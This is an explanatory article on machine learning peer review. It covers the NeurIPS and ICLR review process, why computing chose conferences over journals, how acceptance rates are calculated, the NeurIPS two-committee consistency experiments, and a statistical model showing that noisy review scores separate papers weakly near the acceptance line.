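# Peer review, publication lag and preprints in machine learning

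## How machine learning papers are reviewed and published

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large yearly conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In most sciences, researchers present unfinished work at conferences and publish in journals, but a machine learning conference works more like a journal with one issue a year. Authors submit a complete paper, other researchers read and score it without pay, and the organisers accept or reject it within a few months. An accepted paper counts as published, and often no journal version follows.

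### Three routes for a paper

Authors publish to get a public date that establishes who had the idea first, to reach readers, to have competent people check their work, and to earn a credential they can show to employers and funders. Journals, conferences and preprint servers meet these goals to different degrees.

Journals take submissions year-round. An editor finds two or three referees, who write reports. The authors then revise the paper, and the referees review it again. This is the most thorough review available, and every university recognises journal publication, but the paper is published and read late.

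Conferences fit peer review into a fixed schedule, and researchers present the accepted papers in person. Within the field, a conference paper is at least as good a credential as a journal paper. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance of the Computing Research Association (CRA) for hiring and promotion, ranks conference papers "on par with or preferred to journals". People in the field use "venue" to mean anywhere that accepts papers after peer review, whether a conference or a journal.

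A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, or without it. Most machine learning preprints go on arXiv, a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991 and that became an independent nonprofit in July 2026. Volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its subject category and has some scholarly value, but they do not referee it. Recently, arXiv has also begun to limit what computer scientists may post. Authors get a public date for their work and readers almost at once, but arXiv does not check the results, and a preprint earns little formal credit.

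In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) treats work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous, so reviewers should not reject a submission because of it. Authors have to address anything earlier as prior work. The same rule applies to arXiv preprints and journal articles.

Many authors post a preprint around the time they submit to a conference. They are not allowed to have the same paper under review at two archival venues at once, so a rejected paper has to go through review again at another venue.

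### One round, step by step

A review round is a paper's path through a conference, from submission to decision. The round for ICLR 2027 is nearly over. Its calendar set deadlines of 18 September 2026 for abstracts and 25 September for full papers, followed by reviews on 5 November, discussion with authors until 18 November, and decisions on 16 December, just under twelve weeks after the full-paper deadline. The NeurIPS handbook describes what happens during such a round.

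Authors first register a title, an abstract and an author list, which at NeurIPS they cannot add names to later. About a week later they upload the paper, which at NeurIPS may have up to nine pages of main text. The paper must not name its authors because reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Organisers can reject a paper without full review, which is called desk rejection, if it is not anonymous, is too long or, at ICLR 2026, cites publications that do not exist.

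Reviewers then bid for the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers partly based on these bids. They do not assign a paper to anyone with a conflict of interest, which at NeurIPS includes people who have shared an employer or co-written research with an author in the past three years. NeurIPS reports that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years, and it threatens to reject all the papers of anyone it catches colluding.

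Most reviewers are authors themselves, and conferences increasingly require authors to review, a practice they call reciprocal reviewing. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, each author may submit only one paper that has no co-author qualified to review. NeurIPS hides the reviews of a reviewer's own paper until that reviewer has submitted all their assigned reviews.

NeurIPS reviewers describe a paper's strengths, weaknesses and limitations and write questions for the authors. They also grade its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The overall scale has no neutral score, since 3 is a borderline reject and 4 a borderline accept, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to use both sparingly. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, where a 2 means they quite likely did not understand the central parts of the paper.

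An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes a first summary of the issues the authors would have to resolve. The authors then reply to the reviews in a rebuttal. At NeurIPS, the rebuttal can be up to 10,000 characters per review and can include new results, but the authors cannot upload a revised paper. The area chair and reviewers see the rebuttal only when the rebuttal period closes. They can then exchange messages with the authors for a while, after which the reviewers and area chair continue the discussion in private.

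The area chair recommends a decision and does not have to average the reviewers' scores. NeurIPS tells area chairs to give more weight to the comments than to the scores, and to discount the confidence score, which "may be more a measure of personality". An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers has to write a justification as thorough as a full review. A senior area chair then compares decisions across several area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, review them last.

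After acceptance, authors revise their papers in light of the reviews and present them in person, nearly all as posters and a few as talks. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an outside tally, lists 223 talks and 5,120 posters. NeurIPS reserves the right to cancel an acceptance if nobody presents the paper.

### Why computer science chose conferences

Peter Denning, president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in the early 1980s, recalled how ACM conferences came to be refereed in a letter published in the *Communications of the ACM* letters column "Roots of Publication Delay" (2010). In the late 1960s, ACM's two research journals had such backlogs that papers took two to three years to go from submission to print. ACM was nearly broke and could not pay for more pages. Researchers took their work to the conferences of ACM's special interest groups, and by the 1980s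 the organizers of some of those conferences were asking ACM to classify them as "refereed".

Jonathan Grudin, in *Conferences, Community, and Technology* (2010), doubted that computer science in the United States turned to conferences because the field moves quickly. Physics and neuroscience also move quickly but kept their journals, as did computer science in Europe and Asia for a long time. Grudin attributed the change to cheap printing. By the early 1980s researchers could typeset their own papers, and ACM printed many more copies of each conference's proceedings than attendees needed and sold the rest to libraries and by post. This made conference papers a permanent, widely available record, as journals were meant to be. Libraries preferred thin volumes of lasting value, and acceptance rates fell. Grudin's *Technology, Conferences, and Community* (Communications of the ACM, 2011) reports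 that rates in human-computer interaction fell from almost 50% to 15% before settling between 20% and 25%.

Denning's and Grudin's accounts are more compatible than Grudin allowed. Denning explains why authors wanted to leave journals, and Grudin explains why American conferences in particular could replace them. Grudin's comparison with Europe and Asia does suggest that speed alone doesn't explain the shift, though Grudin offered it as a logical argument and did not test it with data.

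In 1999, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman did much to persuade universities to value conference papers by writing the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. They told promotion committees that experimental computer scientists had good reasons to prefer conferences: papers were published faster, researchers presented their work to their peers, and each paper received four or five reviews, compared with two or three at a journal.

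In *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research* (2009), Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, argued that program committees work under such time pressure that their reviewing "does not rise to the level of careful refereeing". He added that the journal versions, which were supposed to be properly refereed, seldom appeared. He also rejected speed as a reason to favour conferences, since physicists already shared papers quickly on arXiv. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed in the same magazine that August. He proposed that archives should distribute papers, journals should establish reputations, and conferences should go back to bringing people together.

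Defenders of conferences answered that computing journals were slow. In *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research* (2010), Vardi agreed but blamed the community, saying that the same people who met conference deadlines let their journal editing and refereeing slide because it had no deadlines. The theorist Boaz Barak later turned this into an argument for conferences. In a 2016 piece in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that he spent much of his time as an editor chasing reviewers one submission at a time, whereas a conference deadline gets a large batch of papers read in months.

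Citation studies have not settled the argument over conferences and journals. Franceschet's *The Role of Conference Publications in CS* (2010) examined papers on ten popular topics and found 5.41 citations per journal paper and 0.71 per conference paper. Vrettas and Sanderson's *Conferences vs. journals in computer science* (2015) attributed some of the disagreement among earlier studies to their choice of database, since Franceschet's covered journals much better than conferences. Their own comparison of about 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers found no overall advantage for conferences, but a small group of top conferences had the highest average citation rate of any kind of venue. Ambitious authors aim for those conferences, so the overall averages give them little reason to switch to journals. The association that backed conferences in 1999 still backs them, as Amato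 and colleagues' guidance shows.

### OpenReview

ICLR began in 2013 as an attempt to rebuild reviewing and publishing around the web. Its founders complained in *Publication Model* that influential ideas could sit for months or years in "reviewing purgatory". Authors would post their papers on arXiv and send the organisers a link. Anonymous reviews would then appear on a public website, where anyone could comment under their own name.

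Most machine learning conferences now run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website that Soergel, Saunders and McCallum built at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and described in *Open Scholarship and Peer Review* (2013). They modelled reviewing as a series of messages, in which authors send a paper to the chairs, the chairs send it to reviewers, and the reviewers send back reports. Each message can carry permission to read a document or to learn who wrote it. Organisers decide who gets which permission and when, so one site can host conferences with opposite policies. ICLR leaves every submission public with its authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn ones. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors choose whether to publish the reviews of rejected ones.

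Because a whole field relies on OpenReview to hide names, one flaw in the site can expose people across the field. During the discussion period of ICLR 2026, a user exploited OpenReview's programming interface to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value, stopped the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair.

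### What an acceptance rate measures

The acceptance rate is the number of accepted papers divided by the number of submissions, and people treat it as a rough measure of a conference's prestige. Amato and colleagues mention rates below 20% when explaining to outsiders how competitive the field's conferences are. The number of accepted papers is easy to establish, but the number of submissions depends on whether papers that drop out during the process are counted.

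ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Authors withdrew 5,042, the organisers desk-rejected 779, and 13,763 went through to a decision, of which 5,355 were acceptances. (These parts add up to 59 more than the stated total, a gap that shifts the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.) Two rates follow:

- accepted papers over valid submissions: 5,355 / 19,525 = 27.4%
- accepted papers over decided papers: 5,355 / 13,763 = 38.9%

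ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which counts withdrawn papers in the denominator. The same sentence gives the numbers of accepted and rejected papers, and a rate calculated from those alone is 38.9% because it leaves out withdrawals. The lower figure is the better guide for an author deciding whether to submit, since many withdrawn papers would probably have been rejected, although ICLR doesn't break down withdrawals by reason. Authors can see their reviews before the decision, and those with low scores have reason to withdraw, particularly if a rejection would stay on public record. Acceptance rates can be compared between conferences or years only if they use the same denominator.

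Both figures describe a single round of review. Rejected authors can revise and try the next conference, and Denning's letter mentions early studies in which persistent authors eventually published over 90% of their papers, though the evidence for this is thin. A rejection therefore often means a delay and another set of reviewers.

### Two jobs

Publication venues both distribute papers and certify them. Joseph Halpern and David Parkes distinguished these roles in *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (Communications of the ACM, 2011), and expected public archives such as arXiv to take over distribution while journals took over certification. In machine learning, arXiv does distribute the papers, but conferences still certify them, often months after interested readers have seen the work. Experiments have found that this certification depends to a large extent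 on which reviewers a paper happens to get.

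## What happened when two committees reviewed the same papers

NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, about a tenth of its submissions, and compared their decisions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### The 2014 experiment

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the experiment they ran as program chairs of NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2014. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two groups and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the whole field. Each group reviewed all 170 papers in full, and authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each group. A paper got in if either committee accepted it, so no author lost by taking part. The reviewers didn't know which papers were in the experiment, but the area chairs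 did, and Cortes and Lawrence could not rule out that some area chairs went a little easier on those papers.

Before the results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%. Four dropped out. Of the other 166 papers, 22 were accepted by both committees, 43 by only one and 101 by neither. The 26% disagreement rate was close to the forecasts, but it surprised many researchers because each committee had accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

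### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and the new program chairs wanted to know whether decisions had become less consistent as a result. As Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, they picked 10% of papers at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then made a second copy of each paper in OpenReview and randomly divided its reviewers and area chairs between the copies. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, so nobody oversaw both copies.

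This time the chairs did not tell the committees about the experiment. Authors learned of it just before the first reviews appeared, and the chairs asked them to answer each set of reviews independently and keep it confidential. At that point 882 duplicated papers were still under review. The committees reading the original copies accepted 206 of them and those reading the duplicates accepted 195, with 99 papers accepted by both.

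As in 2014, NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee did, unless it had what the organisers called a "fatal flaw". NeurIPS rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had accepted them. The committees could not agree on whether the flaws in two other papers were fatal, and NeurIPS accepted both on conditions that the committees worked out together.

### Between a lottery and perfect agreement

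The disagreement rate is the share of papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects:

- 2014: 43 / 166 = 25.9%
- 2021: 203 / 882 = 23.0%

This is the figure that matters to an author about to submit. Someone reading the accepted list will want to know how much of it would change if the conference ran again with new reviewers. To estimate that, count every acceptance on either side and work out what share of them the other side turned down:

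- 2014: 43 / (43 + 44) = 49.4%
- 2021: 203 / (206 + 195) = 50.6%

The two measures differ widely because committees reject most papers. A paper that both committees reject counts as agreement in the first measure but is left out of the second.

A useful baseline is how often the committees would disagree if each accepted papers at random at its actual rate. In 2014 the committees accepted 25.9% and 26.5% of the papers, so at random one would accept a paper the other rejected in 0.259 × 0.735 + 0.265 × 0.741 = 38.7% of cases. In 2021 the rates were 23.4% and 22.1%, and the same calculation gives 35.1%.

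| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews rounds | 166 | 882 |
| Both sides accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one side accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither side accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement rate in a lottery | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted list a rerun would change | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same share in a lottery | 73.8% | 77.3% |

In both years the committees got about a third of the way from a lottery to perfect agreement.

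The 580 papers that neither side accepted in 2021 include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, left these out because a withdrawn paper cannot produce a disagreement, which gives a disagreement rate of 203 / 764 = 26.6%. The lottery's rate also rises, to 38.7%. Counting the withdrawn papers as agreement is defensible, since authors mostly withdrew when both copies were heading for rejection, but 26.6% is fairer to compare with 2014's 25.9%, which leaves out the papers that did not finish. Huang also warns that the figure 50.6% appears in reports of both experiments with different meanings. In 2014 it is the share of acceptances that the other committee confirmed, and in 2021 it is the share that the other committee rejected.

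Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that the process became more or less noisy as the conference grew. However, the 2014 measurement is rough because it covers only 166 papers. Huang's 95% interval for that year's disagreement rate runs from 19% to 33%, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Cortes and Lawrence were similarly cautious about the headline figure of one half, estimating that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the review were repeated.

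Authors' behaviour may also have skewed the 2021 result. Some told the organisers that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers they commented on that copy alone. This probably raised the disagreement rate a little, because the other copy had less chance of improving its scores. Even if committees disagreed on all 50, those papers would make up only a quarter of the 203 disagreements, though authors may have put less effort into replies for other copies too. Uneven replies may also explain why committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers and 25.8% of the rest.

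### The best papers and a stricter conference

The two committees agreed least on their top-rated papers. NeurIPS gives these papers a talk, either a short "spotlight" or a longer "oral". In 2021 one committee recommended 25 spotlights and the other 23, and each rejected 13 of the other's choices. Counting orals as well, they chose 29 and 25 papers for talks. Three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

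The organisers used these results to estimate how consistent decisions would have been at a stricter or looser conference. Area chairs had marked each recommendation as firm or as one that could move up or down. At the actual threshold, the committees disagreed 35% less often than they would have if each had accepted the same share of papers at random. If NeurIPS had dropped every poster marked as a candidate for demotion, this improvement over chance would have shrunk to 25%. Accepting every rejected paper marked as a candidate for promotion would have left it at 35%. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a much more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices, while a more generous one might not be much less arbitrary. The marks are imperfect evidence, since area chairs sometimes changed a decision late and forgot to update them.

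The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% after excluding papers on which the two committees were only one step apart, such as when one accepted a paper as a poster that could be demoted and the other firmly rejected it.

### What discussion changed

Discussion barely brought the two committees' scores closer together, as it should have if it helped each committee find out how good a paper was. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the organisers' fuller report, gives a correlation between the two committees' mean scores of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores rose and fell exactly together. In 2014 the correlation between the committees was 0.55.

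Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, reported a more encouraging result from a much smaller conference in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, published in Communications of the ACM. In 2018, two committees of 12 members each judged the same 51 submissions to one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms. Bast compared how the committees ranked the papers they considered for acceptance, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after reviewers discussed individual papers, then fell to 0.58 after a final phase of comparing the remaining papers and voting. The lists of accepted papers overlapped by 58%, compared with 24% expected by chance.

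Bast thought these figures were about the best a computer science conference could hope for. The symposium has a close-knit community, both committees followed the same written procedure, and someone reminded members whenever a discussion stalled. NeurIPS has thousands of reviewers who mostly don't know each other. The samples and measures also differ, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from discussion working better in small groups.

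### Weak papers and good papers

The NeurIPS tables cannot establish on their own the usual summary of these experiments, that reviewers can spot bad papers but can't tell good ones apart. In 2014 random committees would have agreed on about 11 acceptances and 90 rejections, and the real ones agreed on 22 and 101. The surplus is 11 papers in both cases because, once the number of acceptances by each committee is fixed, every extra paper that both accept leaves one more that both reject. Telling the two abilities apart takes information about the scores, or about what later happened to the papers.

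In her experiment, Bast called a paper a clear reject if at least one reviewer gave it the lowest score and none gave it a positive one. One committee had 20 clear rejects and the other had 17, and the opposite committee considered none of them for acceptance. The committees agreed much less on clear accepts, which got the top score from every reviewer. There were nine across the two committees, and the opposite committee rejected four of them. Bast found no natural cutoff for acceptance among the papers between the clear rejects and the top.

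Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' average scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22, which is weak but real. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

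Part of this contrast would appear even if reviewers judged good and bad papers equally well. Conferences accept papers largely by score, so accepted papers' scores fall in a narrow range, which tends to weaken correlations. Cortes and Lawrence also acknowledged that citations are a questionable measure of quality. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that, among accepted papers, those with higher scores are more influential. Two other reviewer responses predicted citations better. A yes-or-no judgement of whether the paper might have a major impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also earns a paper more citations.

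### Where the rejected papers went

Cortes and Lawrence also searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS had rejected, looking for similar titles with the same contact author. They found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other venues, 177 were only on arXiv and 76 were PDFs elsewhere online. The most common destinations were two other AI conferences, AAAI with 72 papers and AISTATS with 57. AAAI's deadline came six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions, and the AISTATS deadline came about a month after. ICML published 33 and a later NeurIPS published 15.

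At least a third of the rejected papers were published elsewhere after another wait. The true share is probably higher, since the search would have missed papers whose titles changed a lot. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the papers that NeurIPS accepted.

### How authors ranked their own papers

Authors' own rankings of their papers also often differ from a committee's decisions. Shortly after the NeurIPS 2021 submission deadline, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors who had submitted more than one paper to rank them by scientific contribution, and reported the results in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022). When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. If the rankings were unrelated to the decisions, this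 would have happened 50% of the time.

When two people had written the same pair of papers together, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. Authors disagreed with the conference only slightly more often, so that disagreement is not necessarily the reviewers' fault. Rastogi and colleagues suggested that it may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible, to rank papers objectively. Authors answered the ranking question for only 35.5% of the eligible papers, and those who replied may differ from those who didn't.

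Authors also greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. Their median estimate was 70%, even though the survey included NeurIPS's recent acceptance rate of about 21%. Low estimates were roughly accurate, but those above 35% had no relation to a paper's actual chances.

In 2023, ICML asked authors to rank their own submissions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) reports that 4,505 of the 18,535 authors had two or more submissions. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a later analysis of that data found that review scores adjusted with the authors' rankings estimated a paper's expected score better than the raw scores did. Authors therefore seem to know something about their papers that three or four reviews miss, though they are far from a gold standard.

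### Taste or error

Some disagreement is legitimate, because reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, and two experts can read a paper carefully and still differ about whether its question matters. Cortes and Lawrence also warned against pursuing consistency for its own sake. If every committee chose the papers with the most references, they would all agree and still be wrong. Some mistakes are unavoidable, and they argued that it is better for different committees to make different ones, because otherwise the same kind of paper would lose out every time. In *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence wrote, "Inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". The argument depends on rejected authors being able to submit elsewhere, which the 2014 follow-up suggests many of them do.

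To find out how much of the disagreement was real, the 2021 organisers waited until decisions had been made, then showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two had split. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Those who replied may have been the more diligent ones, and only 18 papers received answers from both committees.

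Differences in taste don't explain all of the disagreement. In some of the split cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke the duplicated 2021 reviews down into individual claims. Only 34% of the claims about a paper also came up in the other committee's reviews. Of the criticisms that a reader could check against the papers, the papers clearly refuted 18%. A language model did the checking using the final version of each paper, which may answer criticisms that were fair when the reviewer made them. Even so, the analysis suggests that a good deal of disagreement comes from reviewers noticing different things, and some from plain mistakes.

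Whether reviewers disagree because of mistakes or differences in taste matters to anyone trying to improve reviewing, since more careful reviewers would make fewer mistakes but would still differ in taste. It matters much less to a hiring committee that treats an acceptance as a measure of merit, because in either case another set of reviewers might well have rejected the paper. Cortes and Lawrence advised against relying on counts of accepted papers to judge individual researchers.

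### Experiments since 2021

No machine learning conference appears to have repeated the experiment since 2021. In October 2026 Huang counted the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements, and a month later *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* based its argument for redesigning conference review on the same two. Conferences have continued to run experiments on other aspects of review. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reported on an ICML 2026 experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to stricter or looser rules on using language models. NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment to study how reviewers work with an AI assistant.

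The usual objection to another two-committee experiment is the extra work. Huang estimates that NeurIPS papers got about 3.9 reviews each in 2021, so reviewing 882 of them twice took about 3,400 additional reviews. Bast found the objection unconvincing because computer science has many large conferences and would hardly notice the load if one of them occasionally ran such a test.

Researchers have instead used public review scores to estimate what a second committee would have decided. Huang simulated ICLR reviewing for 2017 to 2025 and estimated a disagreement rate of 20% to 25%. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) modelled a rerun of ICLR 2027 that accepted 47% of the papers accepted the first time. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how reviewers arrive at their scores. When Huang checked the simulation against the 2021 experiment,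 assuming four reviewers per paper, the simulated committees agreed more often than the real ones had.

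## Why reviewers' scores separate papers so weakly

Simulations like these need a rule for how reviewers score papers. The simplest rule treats a score as the paper's quality plus an error. This explains how two diligent committees can choose such different papers, and it lets us estimate how much reviewing they would need to agree.

### Quality plus error

Suppose every paper has a quality s, and a reviewer who reads it forms the judgement

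x = s + e

where e is an error that differs from one review to the next. Choose the units so that quality has a variance of 1 across papers (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and call the variance of the error v. This v is the review noise: how far reviews of one paper differ, relative to how far papers differ in quality. At v = 4, the typical error is twice the size of the typical gap between a paper and the average one.

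Two reviews of the same paper have s in common and nothing else. Their covariance is therefore the variance of s, which is 1, and each review has a variance of 1 + v. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation:

- two single reviews: 1 / (1 + v)

Averaging k reviews leaves s as it is and shrinks the variance of the error to v / k, because independent errors partly cancel. So for two separate panels that each average k reviews, the correlation is:

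- two panels of k reviews: 1 / (1 + v/k)

For the first round of ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that v, the ratio of the variance among reviews of the same paper to the variance between papers, is 4.21. At that ratio, the expected correlation is 1 / (1 + 4.21) = 0.19 between two reviews of the same paper, and 1 / (1 + 4.21/3) = 0.42 between the average scores of two three-reviewer panels. At NeurIPS 2021, where two committees each assigned about four reviewers to a paper, the correlation between the committees' scores was 0.575 before discussion.

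For two panels' scores to correlate at 0.8, v/k must be 0.25, so each paper would need k = 4.21 / 0.25 = 16.8, or 17 reviews. In early November 2026, 40,458 papers had public ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues use a working figure of three hours per review. At that rate, 17 reviews of each paper would take about 2.06 million hours, or about 1,030 working years of 2,000 hours.

| Reviews per paper | Correlation between two panels | Working years for 40,458 papers |
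|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 182 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 243 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 364 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 607 |
| 17 | 0.80 | 1,032 |

Each extra review takes the same 61 years of work but adds less to the correlation than the one before it. The fourth adds 0.07 and the tenth adds 0.02. The real correlations are also slightly lower than those in the table, which are calculated as if a conference saw each reviewer's exact judgement. Reviewers have to round their judgement to a mark on a form, and with ICLR 2027's marks the correlations drop to 0.16 for single reviews and 0.36 for panels of three.

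The error e includes both carelessness and differences in how reviewers weigh the same strengths and weaknesses. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) measured how much these differences matter at ICLR 2026. Reviewers there marked each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, then gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Kitch and Shah estimated the overall rating that reviewers as a group tend to give for each combination of marks. The median review differed from this estimate by about 0.8 points. Replacing every rating with the estimate would change about 16% of decisions, assuming that the conference simply accepted the papers with the highest average ratings. Some of the differences are probably justified, since a reviewer may care about something that the three marks leave out.

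### Why mistakes collect at the acceptance line

An error in a reviewer's score changes the decision on a paper only if it moves the paper across the acceptance threshold. An outstanding paper can get in despite one harsh review, but a single score can decide the outcome for a paper near the threshold.

At large conferences, many papers fall near the acceptance cutoff. Kitch and Shah ranked 18,789 ICLR 2026 submissions by average rating and set the cutoff so that 29% were accepted. For 38% of the papers, one reviewer changing their rating by one step could be enough to reach the cutoff. If one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper had changed their rating by one step, about 30% of the decisions would have flipped. Reviewers often disagree by at least that much. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared about 112,000 pairs of ICLR reviewers who had rated the same paper, and found that 34% gave the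 same rating, 46% were one step apart and 20% were at least two steps apart.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference with ICLR 2027's noise, rating scale and numbers of reviews, and accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings, roughly the share of reviewed papers ICLR accepted in 2024 and 2025. Of the accepted papers, 41% were not in the top 32% by quality, and 22% were in the bottom half. Accepted papers were still better on the whole, with the median at the 75th percentile of quality, compared with the 38th for rejected papers. But for every paper from the 38th percentile to the 99th, ordinary variation in its average rating could put it on either side of the acceptance line.

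A paper exactly at the 68th percentile of quality, the cutoff for the top 32%, got in 41% of the time rather than half the time, because noise spreads out the ratings. On the model's scale, that paper has a quality of 0.47. Averages of three noisy reviews have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4.21/3) = 1.55, compared with 1 for quality, so an average must reach 0.47 × 1.55 = 0.73 to be in the top 32%. The paper therefore gets in only if its reviewers overrate it by at least 0.26 on average.

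Coarse rating scales make it harder to separate papers at the acceptance line, because many papers fall exactly on it. ICLR went from six rating levels in 2026 to four in 2027, and three reviews on a four-level scale can produce only ten different averages. By 6 November 2026, 8,557 ICLR 2027 papers had three ratings with an average of 2.33, and 7,667 of those had two 2s and a 3. In the simulation, 21% of papers had that average and another 17% were above it, so the line fell on 2.33 at any acceptance rate between 17% and 38%.

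Someone then has to choose among thousands of papers with the same average score. Arbuzov and colleagues broke these ties at random in their simulation, and found that even reviewers who made no errors would have selected only 77.5% of the papers that should have been accepted. Area chairs can do better than random because they read the reviews as well as the scores, but how much better is unknown.

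ICLR had used a four-level scale before, in 2020, when reviewers could give only 1, 3, 6 or 8. Huang found that 23.7% of papers that year received the same score from all their reviewers, compared with 5% to 13% in other years. Huang also converted ICLR 2021's ten-point scores to the four values of 2020 and estimated the noise again. The estimate did not clearly change, but it became about two-fifths less precise. With the coarser scores, disagreement between two simulated committees' decisions rose by about seven percentage points if each broke ties at random, but sometimes fell if both used the same fixed rule.

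The 2020 scale may also have confused later research. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) excludes 2020 from its fits as a COVID-era outlier because reviewers of the same paper disagreed unusually widely. But ICLR reviewers write their reviews in the autumn before the conference, so those reviews date from late 2019, before the pandemic. The scale is a likelier cause, since two reviewers on opposite sides of the line between reject and accept were at least three points apart.

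Reviewers' stated confidence doesn't seem to distinguish accepted from rejected papers when scores are borderline. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) looked at ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 with average scores between 5 and 6, about a third of which were accepted. Reviewers' average confidence was 3.58 out of 5 for the accepted papers and 3.61 for the rejected ones. Agreement among reviewers mattered more, as the scores of accepted papers tended to be closer together.

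### Five years of first-round scores

Arbuzov and colleagues fitted the model to ICLR's public ratings for each year from 2023 to 2027, using scores from before rebuttal or as early in the discussion as they could find. For each year they jointly estimated the noise v and the points at which a reviewer's judgement changes from one mark on the form to the next, choosing the values that best explained the combinations of ratings that papers received. This method needs no information about who reviewed which paper. It also makes years with different rating scales roughly comparable. When they merged the six levels of 2023 to 2025 into four, the estimated noise changed by at most 0.18.

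They then ran simulated conferences with each year's noise, rating scale and reviews per paper, always accepting 32%.

| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Noise v | Correlation of two reviews | Accepted papers that belong | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 2.73 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.31 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 3.58 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
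| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 4.21 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

The first three columns of figures come from the public ratings, and the last two from the simulation. Margins of error mostly overlap between neighbouring years, but the rise over the whole period far exceeds them. The 95% interval for v runs from 2.52 to 2.99 in 2023 and from 4.00 to 4.40 in 2027.

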